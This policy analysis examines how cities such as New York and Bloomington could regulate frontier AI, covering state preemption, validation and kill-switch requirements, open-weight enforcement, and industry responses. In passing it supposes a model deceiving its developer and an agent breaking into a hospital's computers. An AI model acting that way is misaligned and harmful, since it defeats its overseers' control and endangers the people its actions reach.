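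The clause is narrow, so San Francisco can still decide what its own departments buy, regulate employers that use AI, and sue websites that make fake nudes. It could probably also require a bias test for a chatbot sold in the city, because bias isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53. But it couldn't order OpenAI to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. A city council outside California may therefore have more power over the most serious risks than San Francisco's, even though San Francisco is closest to the companies.

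New York's equivalent is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027, with amendments that follow SB 53 closely. The state senate's text defines some safety incidents in almost the same words as California's law, so a city lawyer would check whether the final act also copies California's preemption clause. Some indirect evidence suggests that the act has no such clause that would defeat the package. The Chamber of Commerce had good reason to cite one, but argued only that the council should consider whether its bills are still necessary now that the state has acted.

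Without an express clause, a company would have to argue that preemption is implied. In *Glen Oaks Village Owners v. City of New York* (2025), New York's highest court rejected a similar argument from building owners, who claimed that the state's climate law displaced the city's limits on emissions from large buildings. The court found that the legislature had not meant to take over the whole subject. The ruling helps the city, but a judge might still find a conflict if Intro 2602 kept a model off the market after its developer had done everything the state requires.

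Because Intro 2602 requires approval before release, it also raises a speech problem that the state law mostly avoids. If courts accepted xAI's theory that a model is protected expression, the city would be requiring permission to speak, which is the kind of restriction judges are least willing to allow. The disclosure bill would be easier to defend. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the act would block at least part of both bills.

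Indiana's Home Rule Act limits Bloomington in different ways. Its exception for conduct that a state agency already regulates probably doesn't apply, since no Indiana agency is known to regulate superintelligence, so Thomson's doubts about authority may be too strong on that point. Its exception for private lawsuits rules out a local copy of New York's Intro 2600. The act also caps most ordinance fines at $2,500 for a first violation and $7,500 for later ones. If each day counted as a new violation, a company that deployed a superintelligence in Bloomington would owe about $2.7 million in the first year. It could easily pay that, so the city would have to rely on a court order.

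The European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A council in Munich or Lyon worried about frontier AI can lobby its government or put conditions in its contracts, but it can't add its own licensing scheme.

### A model that residents reach through a browser

Suppose Intro 2602 is in force, and a company that trained its model in Texas offers it through a website to a customer in Queens. An inspector can establish the basic violation in an afternoon by opening an account with a New York billing address, paying for a month, saving the receipt and checking whether the company has a validation report. The city can then fine the company, which can't easily claim that New York courts lack jurisdiction over it, because it sells to New Yorkers. That claim would be even harder for Google to make, since it has about 14,000 employees in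 the city.

The inspector doesn't know what the company did during training or which systems it uses internally. The model she uses may also differ from the one the validator tested, because companies update their models without changing the name. The city can partly check for this by rerunning some of the validator's tests every month through an ordinary account, without telling the company which ones. If the model refused 99 of 100 dangerous requests in May and 80 in June, something about the system has changed.

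The kill switch would be hard to assess. AlleyWatch points out that the bill doesn't settle what counts as a compliant switch. A company can already stop serving a model by turning off its own servers, and an inspector could time a demonstration. That wouldn't stop a stolen copy of the model, or a process that an agent has already started on somebody else's machine. If the city accepts a switch that stops only the company's own service, it will be requiring something that nearly every company already has.

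The council would also have to watch the validators. If companies choose and pay their own, they will tend to hire lenient ones, as some may already do for bias audits of hiring software. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes a similar complaint about the state law, saying that a developer can comply equally well by hiring rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants". The $25,000 fine for validators in Intro 2602 offers some protection, but it may be less than the fee for one large contract. After a year, a resident could ask how many models each validator has failed, since validation that no model fails is probably a formality.

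### An open-weight copy on a private machine

Open-weight models are much harder for a city to control. Suppose a programmer in Bloomington downloads one, disconnects the computer from the internet and runs it in a spare room. The city has no sale to observe and no account to test. Her electricity use looks like that of someone who plays a lot of video games. To find her, the city would have to monitor residents' downloads or search their homes, and a judge wouldn't issue a warrant just because some resident might have a forbidden file.

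If the city did learn about her, it could fine her, but she didn't make the model dangerous. The developer may be a Chinese company with no office or bank account in the United States, and the website that hosts the file may be in another state. No developer can operate a kill switch on a copy that runs offline. Intro 2602 would thus make it illegal to market most open-weight models in New York but wouldn't affect the copies already on people's computers.

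The size of the most advanced models limits the problem for now. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even after heavy compression, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. Someone who wanted to use it seriously would probably rent a server, probably in another state. A superintelligence might need even more hardware, at least at first. Its owner would then need a building and a large power supply, which a city can notice. However, the most powerful computers in Bloomington belong to Indiana University, and a city ordinance probably doesn't bind a state university.

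Thomson was right that Bloomington couldn't enforce its ban against private users without intrusive monitoring, but the city could enforce a narrower ban. The ordinance could apply only to companies that offer a superintelligent system to the public or run one in a commercial data centre in the city, and state that officials may not inspect private devices or internet traffic. This would remove the mayor's strongest objection, though it wouldn't cover a programmer working at home.

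### Whether a company would change its product or leave

A company's response to a New York law would depend on how the cost of compliance compares with its revenue from the city. A large company that earns $400 million a year from customers there would object to spending $5 million to validate its models, but it would comply. A startup with $100,000 in sales to New Yorkers would not pay $200,000 for validation. AlleyWatch expects such firms to block New York customers or delay their launches there, which would leave the market to the companies that worry the council most. The council could prevent this by exempting developers below a certain size. SB 53 similarly reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million.

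Companies have responded to earlier laws both by withholding products and by changing them. In 2018 Google did not offer users in Illinois and Texas an app feature that matched selfies with paintings, apparently because both states restrict the collection of face data. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. When it restored access, it added age checks and a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data for training. Italy has about seven times as many people as New York City, and the authority was applying a law that covered the whole EU.

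A company would also find it technically awkward to withdraw from just one city. Internet addresses often point to the wrong town, and someone who lives in New Jersey and works in Manhattan crosses the boundary twice a day. The company would have to rely on billing addresses, which don't cover free users, or block a much larger area.

If a company complies, some of the benefit reaches people elsewhere. A developer usually trains one model and serves it everywhere, so if a New York validator finds that the model gives usable instructions for an attack, the developer will probably fix it for customers in Ohio as well. But a company can limit disclosures and warning labels to people in New York.

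### How local laws spread upward

Rollo and Menin both hoped to influence governments larger than their own. Sandweiss describes Bloomington's ban as a widely mocked measure meant to spur action elsewhere. One of the best precedents for this approach comes from New York City.

In 2006 New York City's Board of Health required some chain restaurants to post calorie counts on their menus. The restaurants sued, and a federal judge struck the rule down in 2007 because it conflicted with federal law. The city rewrote it to cover all chains with at least 15 outlets nationwide, and an appeals court upheld the new version in 2009. By then California had passed its own law and other places were following. Restaurant chains that had fought the city began to support a national standard because they preferred one menu to several. Congress included a national standard in the Affordable Care Act of 2010,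 although it didn't take full effect until 2018.

Local soda taxes, by contrast, stopped spreading in California after the state intervened. Berkeley passed one in 2014, and San Francisco, Oakland and Albany followed two years later. The drinks industry then backed a ballot measure that would have made it harder for the state's local governments to raise taxes of any kind. To get the industry to withdraw it, the legislature agreed in 2018 to ban new local soda taxes until 2031, though existing ones stayed in place.

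AI companies could follow either path. Like the restaurant chains, they dislike complying with many different laws and may accept a federal rule to avoid it. They also have the money to lobby for a weaker federal law that overrides local rules. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could still count a modest national law as progress, since no city can prevent a catastrophe alone. But Congress would make things worse if it blocked local laws without replacing them with something comparable.

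Cities can also be wrongly credited with ideas that came from elsewhere. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill for third-party verification of frontier developers, dates from July 29, two months before Menin unveiled hers. State attorney general Letitia James opened a portal for AI whistleblowers eight days before the council proposed to pay them. So far, recent policies have spread most clearly from one city to another, as when New York followed Seattle on surveillance pricing.

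A council that mainly wants to make its views known may not need an ordinance. It can pass a resolution asking Congress to act, which raises no questions about home rule or surveillance. Resolutions get less attention, though, and few people outside Bloomington had heard of its council's earlier one. The hearing in New York may have been the better method. It drew national coverage, cost little and put company officials on record, and no company could challenge it as preempted. A council in a less prominent city could still invite former employees to testify by video, though it would have trouble getting the companies to come.

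If New York City protected insiders who report AI dangers, the, protection would mainly help people who work there, and many of the people who train frontier models work in California. Paying insiders for information could reach more of them, because an engineer in San Francisco might have evidence of a violation in New York. The city would need someone who can judge technical claims and a way to pass on reports about dangers that no city law covers. Otherwise, an insider could take a serious personal risk to warn an office that can't act on the information.

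### Whether existing harms should come first

At the October hearing, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, testifying for the privacy group EPIC (2026), urged the council to address the AI harms already affecting New Yorkers rather than concentrate on catastrophe.

The record of New York's earlier laws supports that order of priorities. The city has had rules on hiring software since 2023 but has barely enforced them, and its office for checking the city's own algorithms missed its June deadline. The city understands these problems, has clear authority over them, and can measure whether it has reduced them. A consumer inspector can learn to recognise an unlawful rejection or a hidden surcharge far more easily than signs that a model is deceiving its developer. Two weeks after the hearing, the mayor's administration proposed its rule on automated customer service. Sundaram reports that businesses would have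 to disclose such systems and give help in a "reasonable and timely manner". The rule would not address catastrophic risks, but the department could test compliance by phone next month.

People who fear a catastrophe reply that preventing one can't be put off until other harms are dealt with. A city can compensate a worker whom software wrongly rejected and improve the law after it fails, but it can do neither after extinction. They can add that even a tiny effect would be worth a great deal. If there were a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and a city law reduced that chance by one part in a million, the expected benefit would be about 800 lives worldwide, more than most city programmes save.

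The weak point in that calculation is the figure of one millionth, because nobody knows whether the true effect of a local law is larger, zero or negative. It would be negative if the law provoked Congress into blocking better ones. The size of the danger is a reason for someone to act, but it is not evidence that a city's action will help. Enforcing the hiring law has much smaller benefits, but they are much less speculative.

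Some measures would address both catastrophic risks and everyday harms. Whistleblower protections would cover employees who report that their company hid test results showing that a system was dangerous or biased. Incident reporting, if federal law lets the city require it, would cover a chatbot that misleads tenants as well as an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. The ban on false safety claims resembles consumer protection work the city already does. Intro 2602 competes much more directly with existing work, because the city would need specialists to set standards, check validators and defend the law in court. If the council wants to keep the bill, it could limit it to the largest developers, name the catastrophic risks that validators must test for, and fund the staff separately so that inspectors who handle hiring and housing complaints aren't reassigned.
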